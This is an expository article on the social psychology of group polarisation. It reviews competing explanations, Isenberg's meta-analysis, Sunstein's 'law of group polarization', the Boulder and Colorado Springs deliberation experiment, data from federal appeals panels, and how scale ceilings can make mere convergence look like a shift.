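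Vinokur and Burnstein found that opposing camps moved together less on more popular topics. They took this as support for persuasive arguments theory, which assumes that an argument affects only people who have not heard it before. On a question that everyone has argued about for years, each side already knows most of what the other will say. If this explanation is right, mixed groups should do least to bring people together on the familiar political disputes where reconciliation would be most welcome.

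The divisions in these experiments may also have been easier to bridge than many outside the laboratory. Lamm and colleagues suggested in 1973 that two camps within a group might each become more extreme if members could easily tell them apart, for instance by a characteristic that predated the discussion. Vinokur and Burnstein formed their camps from students who disagreed about the question under discussion. People who also know each other as members of rival parties or religions might be less willing to change their views.

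## Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis and the explanations it compared

Myers and Lamm had a rule for the direction in which groups move, but psychologists disagreed about why groups move. By the late 1970s most of the argument was between two theories. According to one, people in a discussion hear new reasons for what they already believe. According to the other, they learn where everyone else stands and adjust their own position to compare well. In 1986 Daniel Isenberg statistically combined the results of published tests of both theories in a meta-analysis.

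### Persuasive arguments

Persuasive arguments theory, which Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur championed, assumes that every question has a pool of possible arguments on each side and that nobody knows all of them. The arguments a person knows determine that person's attitude, and discussion changes attitudes by passing arguments to people who don't know them.

Four neighbours are considering a cycle lane. All of them know that it would prevent accidents and that it would remove parking spaces. Each also knows one reason in favour that the others have not thought of: less traffic, cleaner air, less noise or more customers for the cafés. If a person's attitude is the number of reasons for the lane minus the number against, each neighbour starts at 2 − 1 = +1. Once they have shared everything, each knows five reasons for and one against, and is at +4. All four now favour the lane more strongly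 than any of them did at the start, although nobody has given way to pressure.

If all four had known the same two reasons in favour, they would have had nothing to tell each other and would have stayed at +1. If they had all known the same two reasons in favour but each had a different objection, they would have started at 2 − 1 = +1, and full discussion would have taken them to 2 − 4 = −2. The theory therefore predicts a move towards whichever side has more arguments that only some members know, which means it does not predict that like-minded groups always polarise.

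That is usually the side the group already favours. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) point out in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* that this is partly because people tend to voice the arguments that support their own view. They cite experiments from 1973 and 1974 in which Burnstein and Vinokur gave people new arguments without telling them the other members' attitudes, and the arguments still produced shifts. In 1974, George Bishop and David Myers found that the number of arguments on each side was a good predictor of how far the average moved.

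Hinsz and Davis (1984), in *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts*, found that the number of arguments and their persuasiveness both mattered. The effect of number was a problem for one version of the theory, in which people take a weighted average of the arguments they know. If someone has heard three arguments of strength 5, a fourth of strength 5 leaves the average at 5, so it should have no effect. A version that adds up the strengths does not have this problem.

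Hearing arguments may not be enough, though. Bishop and Myers found a smaller shift when people received new arguments without taking part in a discussion. In *The Group Polarization Phenomenon* (1976), Myers and Lamm inferred that people have to put an argument into their own words before it changes their attitude. Brauer and colleagues liked the idea but thought the review offered very little hard evidence for it.

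### Social comparison

Social comparison theory can explain a shift even when group members hear no new arguments. It assumes that people like to think they are a little better than average on whatever the group admires. Roger Brown wrote in 1974 that to be virtuous is to be "different from the mean—in the right direction ...". Before a discussion, people have to guess where the average is, and they often guess too low.

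Suppose five people admire generosity. Each rates a proposed charity levy 7 out of 10 and believes most people would give it a 6, so each thinks they are more generous than average. When they talk, they find that the average is 7 and that they are merely typical. To be a point above average again, each must go up to 8, but once everyone does, the average is also 8. Brown's "right degree" is therefore an important part of the theory, because without some such limit they would keep raising their ratings to the end of the scale.

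In a milder version, some people hold a view strongly but play it down because they expect others to find it extreme. When they discover that the others share it, they feel free to admit it. They move up to match the others but have no reason to outdo them.

The obvious test is to tell people what the others think without letting anyone argue. According to Brauer and colleagues, seeing only the group's average or the spread of its answers is enough to make attitudes more extreme. In one such experiment, from 1976, Robert Baron and Gard Roper had people judge the apparent movement of a point of light, which gives them little to argue about. Jagau and Offerman (2017), in *Defaults, Normative Anchors and The Occurrence of Risky and Cautious Shifts*, list 11 studies published between 1974 and 2016 that found shifts after this kind of exposure alone.

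These experiments show that a shift can occur without discussion, but they do not fully rule out persuasive arguments as the cause. Someone who learns that four other people would take a gamble may wonder why and think of reasons they had not considered. Burnstein and Vinokur made this objection in the 1970s. It is hard to refute because experimenters cannot keep participants from thinking of arguments on their own.

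Glenn Sanders and Baron proposed a compromise in 1977, suggesting that people move because they want to compare well and that arguments make moving easier. Burnstein and Vinokur rejected it in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, saying that arguments alone were an adequate explanation. Their experiments the following year supported this view, as the two camps in evenly split groups moved closer together.

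### What Isenberg pooled

Isenberg collected 33 independent tests from 21 articles published between 1974 and 1982. He expressed each result as a correlation, which is 0 if the proposed cause had no relation to the shift and 1 if the shift followed it perfectly. The average was about 0.75 for persuasive arguments and about 0.44 for social comparison. He concluded that both processes contribute to group polarisation and that persuasive arguments tend to have larger effects.

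Other researchers reached a similar conclusion from separate evidence. *A Review of Our Research on Group Polarization* summarises 11 experiments, most of them done in West Germany, on risk attitudes, probability estimates and negotiating positions. Almost all of them found polarisation, and together they supported persuasive arguments somewhat more than social comparison. Macmillan's *Group Decision Making*, a textbook chapter, cites Isenberg for the view that both theories have held up over time.

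Isenberg's averages are correlations, so they measure how closely the shift followed a cause, regardless of how far anyone moved. People sometimes mistake them for a measure of how strongly discussion polarises groups. If every additional argument moved a group by exactly a hundredth of a point, the correlation between arguments and movement would be 1, even though the movement would be too small to matter.

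The two averages also don't show how much of an ordinary group's shift comes from each process. An experimenter who gives some people ten new arguments and others none will probably get a higher correlation than one who gives some people three and others two. The gap between 0.75 and 0.44 could be partly due to experimenters being able to vary arguments more easily than a person's wish to look good.

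Isenberg's averages are also vulnerable to publication bias, since he pooled published articles, and journals tend to print positive results while researchers tend not to submit the others. It is difficult to say which theory benefited, because evidence against one often supported the other and was therefore publishable. The bias is more worrying for the basic effect, because researchers studying what causes the shift would have had little use for an experiment in which groups did not shift.

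Published effects in other parts of the social sciences have shrunk a great deal when studies were repeated. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports a median correlation of 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Some of this drop was to be expected, because the project repeated only positive results, which are more likely to have been inflated by chance. Selection for positive results probably affected the early literature on group polarisation too, but nobody can infer from these figures how much smaller its true effect would be.

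### Later evidence on the basic effect

Dodoiu, Leenders and van Dijk returned to Stoner's original question thirty years after Isenberg, in *A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions* (2016). They found that groups tended overall to take more risk than individuals. This tendency depended on how much members learned about each other's preferences, the culture in which the study took place, how much the decision affected the people making it, and whether the task favoured risk or caution.

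This doesn't vindicate the risky shift, because Cartwright's objection to averages applies to it. The pooled result depends on the mix of tasks that researchers happened to use, and the fourth condition is consistent with that. The first condition also fits social comparison, since people can't respond to preferences they don't know about. The average is of shifts towards risk or caution, so it doesn't estimate how far groups move in the direction they already lean.

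A better estimate would come from a registered replication, in which a journal accepts the plan before anyone knows the result and publishes the outcome regardless. Ideally, many laboratories would run the same procedure on like-minded groups, with controls who answer twice without talking. Psychologists have done this for many well-known findings, but apparently not for this one. The case for group polarisation still rests on many separate experiments. Brauer and colleagues counted more than 200 by 1995, and *Frame-Induced Group Polarization in Small Discussion Networks* (2017) refers to hundreds. With so many successes, the effect is unlikely to be pure chance, but publication bias could still have inflated its size in every one of them.

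### Identity and rival groups

Self-categorisation theory, which social psychologists developed in the 1980s, explains the shift through group identity. When people think of themselves as members of a group, they move towards the position that seems most typical of it. Which position seems typical depends on the other groups they compare themselves with, because people look for one that is close to their fellow members' views and far from those of outsiders.

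The theory's measure of this is the meta-contrast ratio, which is a member's average distance from the outsiders divided by their average distance from the rest of the group. Suppose four members stand at 0, +1, +2 and +2 on a scale from −3 to +3, and the outsiders all stand at −2. The member at +1 is 3 points from the outsiders and, on average, 1 point from the other members, so their ratio is 3. The members at +2 are also 1 point from the others on average but 4 points from the outsiders, so their ratio is 4. The member at 0 has a ratio of 1.2. The most typical position is therefore +2, and a group that converges on it will move beyond its starting average of 1.25. Without the outsiders, +1 and +2 would be equally typical, because members at both positions are the same average distance from the rest of the group.

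If this is why groups polarise, reminding people of a rival group should make them polarise more. Krizan and Baron (2006), in *Group polarization and choice-dilemmas*, had people discuss choice dilemmas with or without explicit knowledge of an out-group's positions. This knowledge did not affect how much they polarised. Participants gave little sign of having thought about outsiders unprompted, and those who had did not polarise more. Participants did identify with their own group, but how strongly they identified with it was unrelated to how closely they conformed to its consensus afterwards.

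These results are strong evidence that groups can polarise without thinking of a rival group. But choice dilemmas, such as advising an imaginary engineer about his career, rarely bring a rival to mind, and Krizan and Baron limited their conclusion to these tasks. Supporters of a political party would be a fairer test of whether rivalry can add to the shift, because they usually know the other party's views well.

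### Repeating one's own view

All the explanations so far concern what people learn from or about others. But members of a group also talk, and stating a view several times may strengthen it. The effects of speaking and hearing are almost impossible to separate in an ordinary discussion, because the topics people speak about most are also the ones they hear about most. Brauer, Judd and Gliner designed two experiments to separate these effects.

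In the first, 140 students at the University of Colorado formed 35 groups of four who agreed on five political issues, such as health care and military spending. Group members talked only in pairs, 15 times each, and in every meeting each person spoke for 30 seconds on an assigned issue while the other listened. The schedule varied how often people spoke on an issue, from never to six times, almost independently of how often they heard about it.

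Afterwards the students marked their attitudes on a 29-point scale. After adjustment for initial differences, they averaged 5.81 points from neutral on the issues they had discussed and 4.84 on other issues, a gap of about 3.5% of the scale. Each additional statement of a student's own view added 0.09 points. Students spoke about 2.6 times on each agreed issue, so repetition would account for roughly a quarter of the gap.

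Hearing others speak more often had no reliable effect, but hearing from more people appeared to matter. Each additional person added 0.21 points, although this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It could support either of the older theories, since a new speaker may both offer a new argument and show that another person holds the shared view.

The second experiment was closer to a normal conversation. Groups of three talked for 16 minutes while an experimenter counted how often each person spoke on each issue. Average distance from neutral rose from 8.36 to 8.85 points, an increase of just under 2% of the scale. No control group answered twice without talking, so the increase alone is not enough to establish that discussion caused it. People again became more extreme on issues they had spoken about more often, this time by 0.29 points per statement, but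 not on issues they had only heard more about.

In half of these groups, the researchers secretly told one member to reuse the others' arguments, with phrases such as "As Jennifer pointed out earlier". In the other half, they told one member to avoid doing so. Each statement of a person's own view added 0.44 points in the first set of groups and 0.14 in the second. The evidence for this difference is tentative, because it reached the usual threshold for statistical significance only after the researchers excluded one group whose members had almost nothing to say about any of the issues.

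Brauer and colleagues thought people probably feel vindicated when someone else uses their argument. They saw this as an extension of persuasive arguments theory in which people persuade themselves, with some help from their listeners.

### Majorities, defaults and unequal influence

Other explanations don't require new arguments or a wish to stand out. The experiments on decision rules showed that majority voting alone can make a joint decision riskier or more cautious than the average of the members' preferences. Conformity can have a similar effect on individual choices when dissenters give in to a majority, and Lamm and colleagues thought this explained most of the early results.

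Jagau and Offerman tested conformity against a more mathematical theory, which Kfir Eliaz and colleagues proposed in 2006. In this theory, voting in a group is itself a gamble, because a person's vote may not decide the outcome. Eliaz and colleagues showed that people who give bad outcomes extra weight could vote differently in a group from how they would choose alone, even if they cared nothing about the other members.

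Suppose someone can have 5 euros for certain or toss a coin for 20 euros, and treats any probability as if it were its square. A 50% chance then counts as 25%, so the coin toss is worth 20 × 0.25 = 5 euros, the same as the safe option. Now put this person in a group where their vote decides the matter 40% of the time and the group otherwise takes the safe option. A vote for the coin toss gives a 20% chance of 20 euros, a 60% chance of 5 and a 20% chance of nothing. The theory values this as

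20 × 0.2² + 5 × (0.8² − 0.2²) = 3.8

A vote for the safe option guarantees 5 euros, so the person now prefers safety. If the group's default is the coin toss, the values swap and the person votes for risk. The theory therefore predicts shifts towards the group's default.

In the experiment, people chose between a risky and a safe gamble. They met the other group members briefly but could not discuss the choice. Some then learned what the majority preferred, some faced a default, and for some the decision also affected the other members' winnings. Risky and cautious shifts were equally common. The default had no significant effect, but people showed a strong tendency to switch to the majority's preference, most of all when their choice affected the others' winnings. In that situation, the most common switch was from the risky gamble to the safe one, to match a cautious majority.

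This is good evidence for conformity, at least when there are only two options. It does not count against social comparison as a further cause, because members of the majority had already chosen the option on their side and could not move further in that direction.

Influence also varies between members, and the sociologist Noah Friedkin built a theory on that. In a 1999 article, Friedkin argued that choice shifts are a ubiquitous result of the unequal influence that develops in any discussion. Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's model of social influence has each member repeatedly combine the group's current opinions with their own starting opinion:

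new opinion = a × (weighted average of current opinions) + (1 − a) × starting opinion

Here *a* measures how open the person is to influence, and the weights measure how much that person listens to each member, including themselves. If everyone is fully open and uses the same weights, the group agrees at once on the weighted average of its starting views.

Five group members start at 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9 on a ten-point scale, an average of 7.4. If they have equal influence, they agree on 7.4 and the group does not shift. If the member at 9 has 40% of the influence and the others have 15% each, they agree on 7.8, and the group has polarised. If the member at 6 has the 40% instead, they agree on 7.05, and the group has moderated.

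Unequal influence can therefore explain why individual groups shift in either direction. For it to explain why like-minded groups *usually* become more extreme, members with stronger views must have more influence than the others, whether because they are more confident, talk more or are harder to persuade. A weighted average can never lie outside the opinions that go into it, so under this model no group can become more extreme than its most extreme member was at the start. Macmillan notes that this sometimes happens. Persuasive arguments can explain such cases, as the neighbours' move from +1 to +4 shows, and so can the competitive version of social comparison.

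### Where the predictions differ

The theories are difficult to separate in an ordinary discussion, where people hear arguments, learn each other's positions, repeat themselves and defer to confident members all at once. But the theories make different predictions about when the shift should grow or disappear.

| Explanation | The shift should grow when | The shift should vanish when |
|---|---|---|
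| Persuasive arguments | Members know different reasons on the same side | Everyone already knows the same reasons |
| Social comparison | Members underestimate how strongly others hold an admired view | Members already know each other's positions, or admire neither side |
| Self-categorisation | Members have a rival group in mind | They have no rival group in mind |
| Repeated expression | Members state their views often and hear others echo them | Members only listen |
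| Conformity | A small minority faces a clear majority | The group starts unanimous |
| Unequal influence | Members with stronger views have more influence | All members have equal influence |

More than one theory may be right, and which matters most may depend on the circumstances. Hale (1984) predicted in *Ambiguity as a Mediator of Choice Shift Processes* that people would rely more on comparison with others when a situation was ambiguous and more on arguments when it was clear.

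A useful test is a group whose members all start at the same point. Conformity and unequal influence predict no shift, because the members have no differences to resolve. Persuasive arguments theory predicts a considerable shift if they reached that point for different reasons. *Frame-Induced Group Polarization in Small Discussion Networks* describes a similar experiment, in which groups of people who backed the same team discussed online how much to bet on it. The groups with more initial disagreement polarised more, which favours the theories in which a shift comes from reaching agreement. The analysis covered only groups whose members all ended on the same bet, so it can't show what happens when members still disagree after discussion.

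Groups that backed the favourite also polarised more than groups that backed the underdog. Neither classic theory readily explains this. Members of both kinds of group presumably had different pieces of information in support of their team, so sharing this information should have raised the bets of both. If the members admired risk-taking, that should also have raised bets on either team.

The study's own explanation is that people bet money but argue about something else, such as how likely the team is to win. For example, three people might want to bet 2, 5 and 8 dollars because they put the team's chances at 60%, 70% and 74%. In dollars, the middle person is equally far from the other two. But in their estimates of the team's chances, that person is 4 percentage points from the highest bettor and 10 from the lowest, so those two agree first and form a majority that the third person joins.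 The group ends up betting more than its original average of 5 dollars. This explanation doesn't require anyone to be especially stubborn or eager to impress, but it does require some initial disagreement.

### When a shift is reasonable

Becoming more extreme after a discussion is sometimes the correct response to the evidence. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a particular disease, and five doctors separately examine the patient, each using a different test. Each test on its own justifies 70% confidence that the patient has the disease. If the doctors pool their results, their confidence should be much higher than the 70% average.

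At 70% the odds are 7 to 3, so each result is 7/3 times as likely if the patient has the disease as if not. When the results are independent, meaning that an error in one makes an error in another no more likely, the probability calculus says to multiply these ratios:

(7/3)⁵ = 16,807/243 ≈ 69.2

The prior odds were even, so the odds of disease are now about 69 to 1, a probability of 98.6%. All five doctors should leave the meeting far more confident than any of them was on arrival. That is a shift of 28.6% of the probability scale, several times the shifts in the classic attitude experiments, though the comparison is loose because attitude scales do not measure probabilities. The example shows that a shift is not irrational just because it takes a group beyond all its members' starting views.

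The doctors would not need to discuss their reasoning, because knowing that the other four had independently reached 70% would be enough to justify each doctor in moving to 98.6%. This makes the mere-exposure experiments harder to interpret, since people who move after seeing others' answers may be treating those answers as evidence rather than trying to outdo anyone. That explanation is less plausible when the question is largely a matter of taste.

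Shared evidence removes the justification. If all five doctors have read the same laboratory report, they should still be 70% confident after the meeting. If three have read one report and two have read another, independent one, they should be about 84.5% confident. Doctors who mistake one report for five independent ones will be 98.6% confident in conclusions that are wrong 30% of the time. Friends who all follow the same news source can make the same mistake when they take their agreement as confirmation.

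Pooling can also mislead when people share selectively. In the version of the cycle-lane example where each neighbour knew a different objection, they would have stayed in favour of the lane if they had all kept their objections to themselves, even though the complete set of reasons would have turned them against it. Because people tend to voice arguments for their own side, a sensible listener should give less weight to a run of favourable arguments from a group that already favoured the proposal.

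By this standard, the students in Brauer and colleagues' first experiment were partly reasonable. Hearing from more people seemed to move them, while hearing from the same number of people more often did not. This is reasonable because a new speaker is more likely than a familiar one to have new information. The effect of repeating their own views is much harder to defend. A student who hears their own argument repeated by someone else in the group may count the same evidence twice, because the repetition can feel like independent support.

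## The Colorado experiment and the "law of group polarization"

Psychologists had mostly tried to explain group polarisation. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein was more interested in what it meant for juries, courts, legislatures and the internet. In *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999), he argued that deliberation tends to push groups, and the individuals in them, further in the direction they already leaned.

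Ten years later, Sunstein (2009) wrote in *Going to Extremes* that "Groups go to extremes." The next sentence adds that this *usually* happens, but the claim is still very broad. Sunstein writes that the effect is not limited to particular periods, nations or cultures. He thinks it helps to explain fascism, the Rwandan genocide, Islamic terrorism and the financial crisis of 2008.

### How strong the law is

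The word "extreme" makes the claim sound bigger than it is. In the 1999 paper, Sunstein defines it relative to where a group started. By this definition, a group that moves from weak support to slightly stronger support has become more extreme. *Going to Extremes* opens with Moscovici and Zavalloni's French experiment, in which, Sunstein writes, participants moved towards "far greater distrust" of the United States. But after the discussion, their average was still closer to neutral than to the end of the scale.

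Sunstein also lists exceptions to the law and calls the findings "statistical regularities, no more". A group may not polarise if the people defending its initial view argue badly or if a dissenter argues unusually well. Groups drawn equally from two opposed camps tend to move towards the middle, and people rarely shift much on questions they have already thought about a lot.

These qualifications are often overlooked. *College Students Aren't As Liberal As You Think*, a Stanford thesis, sets out to disprove what it describes as a widely accepted universal law that homogeneous groups *always* become more extreme. A single counterexample would disprove such a law, and Sunstein's 1999 paper already notes one, a group in Stoner's original experiment that did not polarise.

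The weaker version, that groups often shift further in the direction they already lean, is much harder to refute. But Sunstein also predicted more specifically, as Myers had in 1982, that groups that start further from neutral will shift more. According to Turner, apparently only two studies, from 1967 and 1972, tested this in detail, and nobody has established it for political opinions.

Sunstein's best evidence from a legal setting came from an experiment he ran with David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman, in which 300 mock juries decided how severely to punish a company. When they used a numerical punishment scale, juries with an initial median of 3 or below tended to settle on a number below that median, and juries with an initial median above 3 tended to settle on a number above it. The law of group polarization predicts this pattern, although it is only a choice shift.

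When juries set punitive damages in dollars, however, deliberation raised low awards as well as high ones. Sunstein attributes this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which arguing for a harsher punishment of a company is easier than arguing for a lighter one. Most of the law students he later asked agreed. The explanation is plausible, but it means that the direction a group moves depends on more than its initial lean. If one side is easier to argue for, groups on both sides may move towards it.

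Sunstein's evidence from real juries is weaker. When a jury reaches a verdict, the majority's view before deliberation predicts it about 90% of the time, which mainly shows that majorities win. Sunstein quotes Roger Brown's opinion that this is powerful presumptive evidence of polarisation. But if a jury goes from 9–3 for conviction to 12–0, three people have changed their vote, and the other nine may be no more certain than they were.

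### What Sunstein concluded about deliberation

At the time, many political theorists were enthusiastic about deliberative democracy, the idea that citizens and their representatives should settle questions by exchanging reasons. Sunstein distinguished two arguments for it. The first is that deliberation is a fair way to make a decision that will bind everybody, and group polarisation doesn't undermine this argument. The second is that deliberation helps people find the right answer. There is little reason to believe it does if discussion merely pushes a group further in the direction it already leaned. Sunstein thought the result could be far worse than taking the median of members' views before the discussion.

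Sunstein thought that the members of such a group may be responding sensibly to the arguments they hear, but hearing a lopsided selection of them. He also thought that the more extreme view could be right, and gave the antislavery movement as an example of a good cause that polarisation had probably helped.

As a remedy, Sunstein proposed putting people with different views in the same group. He argued that the law of group polarization strengthens the case for requiring American regulatory commissions to have members from both parties, and for avoiding panels of judges who were all appointed by presidents of the same party. The difficulty is deciding which views to include, since few people would want to include a defence of slavery. Deliberation would be pointless if we had to know the right answer before choosing the participants. Sunstein replied that we can often tell which views are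 reasonable without knowing which one is correct.

Sunstein also speculated about groups that meet repeatedly. If every meeting pushes the members a bit further, they could end up with opinions that none of them would have accepted at the start. This part of the theory would matter most for cults and terrorist cells, but he admitted that it was a thought experiment, because there appeared to be no studies of it. Nearly all the experiments had measured the effect of one conversation. Multiplying that effect by the number of meetings would be a mistake if members run out of new arguments or finish adjusting to each other in the first meeting.

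### Boulder and Colorado Springs

In 2005 Sunstein, Schkade and Reid Hastie tested the law on ordinary citizens, and published the results in 2007 and again in 2010. They recruited 63 adults in Colorado and put them in ten groups, usually of six. Five groups came from Boulder, which is known for being liberal, and five from Colorado Springs, which is known for being conservative.

The researchers checked that participants fitted these reputations by asking what they thought of well-known political figures. People in Boulder who liked Dick Cheney, the Republican vice president, could not take part, and neither could people in Colorado Springs who disliked him. But, as Sunstein says, they did not screen anyone for their views on the three questions that the groups were going to discuss:

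- whether the United States should sign an international treaty to combat global warming
- whether employers should practise affirmative action, by giving preference to members of traditionally disadvantaged groups
- whether states should allow same-sex couples to enter civil unions

Participants first rated each proposal privately from 1 (disagree very strongly) to 10 (agree very strongly). The groups then discussed each question for 15 minutes and tried to agree on a verdict. After all three discussions, everybody filled in the same private form again. (*Going to Extremes* gives the scale as 0 to 10, but the published experiment used 1 to 10, which makes the midpoint 5.5 and the range 9.)

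| City | Question | Before | After | Shift in points | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulder | Global warming treaty | 9.19 | 9.44 | +0.25 | 2.8% |
| Boulder | Affirmative action | 5.81 | 6.38 | +0.57 | 6.3% |
| Boulder | Civil unions | 9.22 | 9.69 | +0.47 | 5.2% |
| Boulder | All three | 8.07 | 8.50 | +0.43 | 4.8% |
| Colorado Springs | Global warming treaty | 5.13 | 2.97 | −2.16 | 24.0% |
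| Colorado Springs | Affirmative action | 2.84 | 1.61 | −1.23 | 13.7% |
| Colorado Springs | Civil unions | 2.48 | 2.19 | −0.29 | 3.2% |
| Colorado Springs | All three | 3.48 | 2.26 | −1.22 | 13.6% |

All six averages moved away from the midpoint. In 26 of the 30 discussions, the group moved further to its own side. Views within groups also converged, as the median spread fell from 1.17 points to 0.69. The gap between the two cities grew from 4.59 points to 6.24, so in this case group polarisation did push the two camps further apart. About three-quarters of that increase came from Colorado Springs.

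The shifts in Boulder are about the same size as those in the experiments of around 1970. The overall shift in Colorado Springs is much larger, and exceeds any attitude shift in those experiments. Even so, Sunstein sometimes overstates the results. He writes that Boulder's liberals went from mildly to strongly favourable towards affirmative action, but their average after discussion was 6.38, less than a point above the midpoint.

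### The global warming result

The biggest and strangest shift in the experiment was in Colorado Springs on the climate treaty. The city started at 5.13, only 0.37 points below the midpoint, and ended at 2.97. This question accounts for almost 60% of the city's total movement. Without it, the average shift there falls from 13.6% of the scale to 8.4%.

Sunstein's prediction about initial extremity implies that a city starting this close to neutral should move very little, but this was the largest shift in the experiment. Boulder started at 9.19 on the same question and moved by only a quarter of a point. That comparison is not entirely fair, because Boulder could have risen by at most 0.81 points on the scale. But Colorado Springs started at 2.48 on civil unions and moved by just 0.29, though it could have fallen by almost 1.5 points.

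The groups were like-minded about Dick Cheney, but it is also doubtful whether they were like-minded about the treaty. An average of 5.13 could come from people who all had weak opinions, or from supporters and opponents who roughly cancelled out. Sunstein says that most of the conservatives were neutral, which suggests the former. In either case, this was not a group of opponents becoming more opposed. If the same people had started at 5.9 and ended at 2.97, we would have to call the shift moderation, even though the discussions might have been almost identical.

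One possible explanation is that people who had not thought much about the treaty worked out during the discussion what conservatives were supposed to think of it. This would fit self-categorisation theory, in which members move towards whatever position seems typical of their group. Another is that the participants knew more arguments against treaties than for them, in which case persuasive arguments theory would predict the shift. We can't tell from the experiment which is right. Under either explanation, a group's general politics can move it a long way on a question where it barely leans, and this may be a more important finding than the one the experiment was designed to test.

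### How much ten groups can establish

The 30 discussions were not independent, because the same ten groups held all of them. A persuasive person in one Colorado Springs group, for example, could have affected its results on all three questions. If the discussions had been independent and each equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least 26 going the predicted way would have been about three in 100,000. Each city also had only five groups, so one or two unusual ones could change its average a lot.

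The experiment also had no control group, so we can't say how much of the 13.6% in Colorado Springs was due to discussion. Participants had been thinking about politics for most of an hour, and they may have guessed that the researchers had put them with people like themselves. Either could have made their answers more extreme. Regression to the mean is less of a worry, since the researchers did not select people for extreme answers on these questions.

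Another problem is that members had just spent 15 minutes on each question trying to agree on an answer, and some may have repeated the agreed answer on the private form to be consistent. Myers and Bishop's students polarised without having to agree, so a shift does not require a consensus task, but the task could have made this one larger. It probably also contributed to the fall in spread, which matters because Turner calculates that convergence alone could plausibly have produced five of the six shifts.

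Nobody gave the participants balanced information, either. The experiment was therefore a reasonable imitation of a conversation among friends, but a poor test of the deliberation that political theorists were recommending. Deliberative polls supply balanced material, and Sunstein had already noted in 1999 that they showed no systematic polarisation.

Finally, all ten groups were politically homogeneous, so the experiment can't show that mixing people with different views, as Sunstein advised, would have helped.

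### Judges as a natural experiment

For a comparison with mixed groups, Sunstein studied the federal courts of appeals, which assign judges at random to panels of three. Some panels have only judges appointed by presidents of one party, and others are mixed. He and his colleagues collected tens of thousands of votes, mostly on politically contested subjects, and classified each as liberal or conservative.

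Democratic appointees cast liberal votes 15 percentage points more often than Republican appointees overall, and 34 points more often when the researchers compared only judges on single-party panels. In gay rights cases, the gap was 41 points overall and 86 points on single-party panels. Nearly all of the increase came from Democratic appointees, who voted for gay rights 57% of the time overall and 100% of the time on all-Democratic panels. Republican appointees did so 16% of the time overall and 14% on all-Republican panels.

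This large sample of real decisions with random assignment is better evidence than the Colorado experiment that a group's composition matters. But it doesn't clearly show polarisation, because nobody recorded how the judges would have voted alone. Suppose a Democratic appointee deciding alone would vote liberally 55% of the time. A 10-point gap between like-minded and mixed panels could then mean that like-minded colleagues raise this to 65%, which is polarisation, or that mixed panels lower it to 45%, which is moderation. A judge may also go along with two colleagues simply to avoid writing a dissent.

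Sunstein found no effect of panel composition in cases on abortion, capital punishment or national security. He suggests that judges feel too strongly about these subjects for their colleagues to influence them. That seems right, but this exception is a problem for a law meant to help explain fanaticism, because fanatics also feel strongly. Polarisation may do more to turn mild opinions into firm ones than to make firm opinions more extreme.

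### A follow-up with a control group

In *Partisan underestimation of the polarizing influence of group discussion*, Keating, Van Boven and Judd (2016) reported two further experiments on political discussion among like-minded people. They wanted to find out whether people notice when a discussion changes their minds.

The participants were students at the University of Colorado Boulder. CU Boulder's *Like-minded discourse breeds extremism* (2016) reports that about 80 took part in the first experiment, in 2011, and discussed whether Barack Obama or George W. Bush was the better president. In the second experiment, in 2012, about 350 students in 66 groups discussed whether to support Obama or Mitt Romney in that year's election. The researchers grouped students who were on the same side and gave them 15 minutes to talk. Students rated their attitudes before and after, and also tried to remember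 their original ratings.

The groups polarised in both experiments. The second also had a control condition without discussion, and CU Boulder reports that discussion caused more polarisation than identifying with a group and thinking about one's own attitude did. This fills the most serious gap in the 2005 experiment, with far more groups. The students were also like-minded on the question itself, unlike the Colorado Springs participants on the climate treaty.

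However, in the second experiment the researchers appointed a discussion leader with extreme views, and compared the discussions with no discussion at all. Political meetings often have such leaders, so the design is reasonably realistic. But if members with strong views polarise a group by having more influence than the others, as Friedkin's theory allows, putting one of them in charge should enlarge the shift. A group of friends without a leader might move less.

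Conservative students tended to shift more in both experiments. Keating suggested that Romney's supporters may have had more room to move because they started out more moderate. Room to move doesn't seem to fully explain the similar pattern in 2005, because Boulder's average covered 22% of the remaining distance to its end of the scale, while Colorado Springs' average covered 49%. Two cities and three questions are a weak basis for conclusions about conservatives in general.

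The students underestimated how much their attitudes had changed. In the first experiment they noticed no change, and in the second they noticed only some of it. Keating and colleagues found that students remembered their earlier attitudes as more extreme than they had been. For example, a student who moved from 6 to 8 on a ten-point scale might remember starting at 7, and so notice only half of the change. Among students who had started with the same attitude, those who ended up more extreme also remembered starting out more extreme, which suggests that people work out what they used to think partly from what they think now.

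CU Boulder reports that students who had a discussion underestimated how much their views had changed by more than the controls did. People can be expected to underestimate somewhat whenever they change their minds, and students whose views shift further have more change to underestimate. Even so, members of a political group are unreliable judges of whether its meetings have made them more extreme, and a study that asks people afterwards how much a discussion changed them will probably find too small an effect.

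## Whether convergence alone could explain the published shifts

Most attitude experiments use a short scale with fixed endpoints. Someone who marks +3, "strongly agree", may feel slightly or much more strongly than someone who marks +2, but the answer is the same either way. Psychologists call this a ceiling effect. It usually makes polarisation harder to detect, because a group already near the end of the scale has little room to move outwards. But in the fourth chapter of the 2021 thesis, prepared as a paper with Paul Smaldino, Turner argues that a ceiling can also make a group that has only converged appear to have polarised.

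### How a scale can create a shift

Four people could hold real views of +1, +1, +1 and +5 on a scale that stops at +3. Their real average is 2, but they mark 1, 1, 1 and 3, which average 1.5. After discussion, they all converge on their real average and mark 2. The recorded average has risen by half a point, or 8% of the scale, although the real average has not changed. The fourth person's view became three points more moderate, but their mark fell by only one point.

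Turner's model applies this idea to a large population. It assumes that people's underlying views follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each person marks the option nearest to their view, and anyone beyond the last option marks the last option. The share of people who choose option k is then

p(k) = Φ((θk − μ)/σ) − Φ((θk−1 − μ)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and θk−1 and θk are the lower and upper boundaries of option k. On a scale from −3 to +3, the option +1 covers views from 0.5 to 1.5, while +3 covers everything above 2.5. Multiplying each option by its share and adding up the results gives the recorded average.

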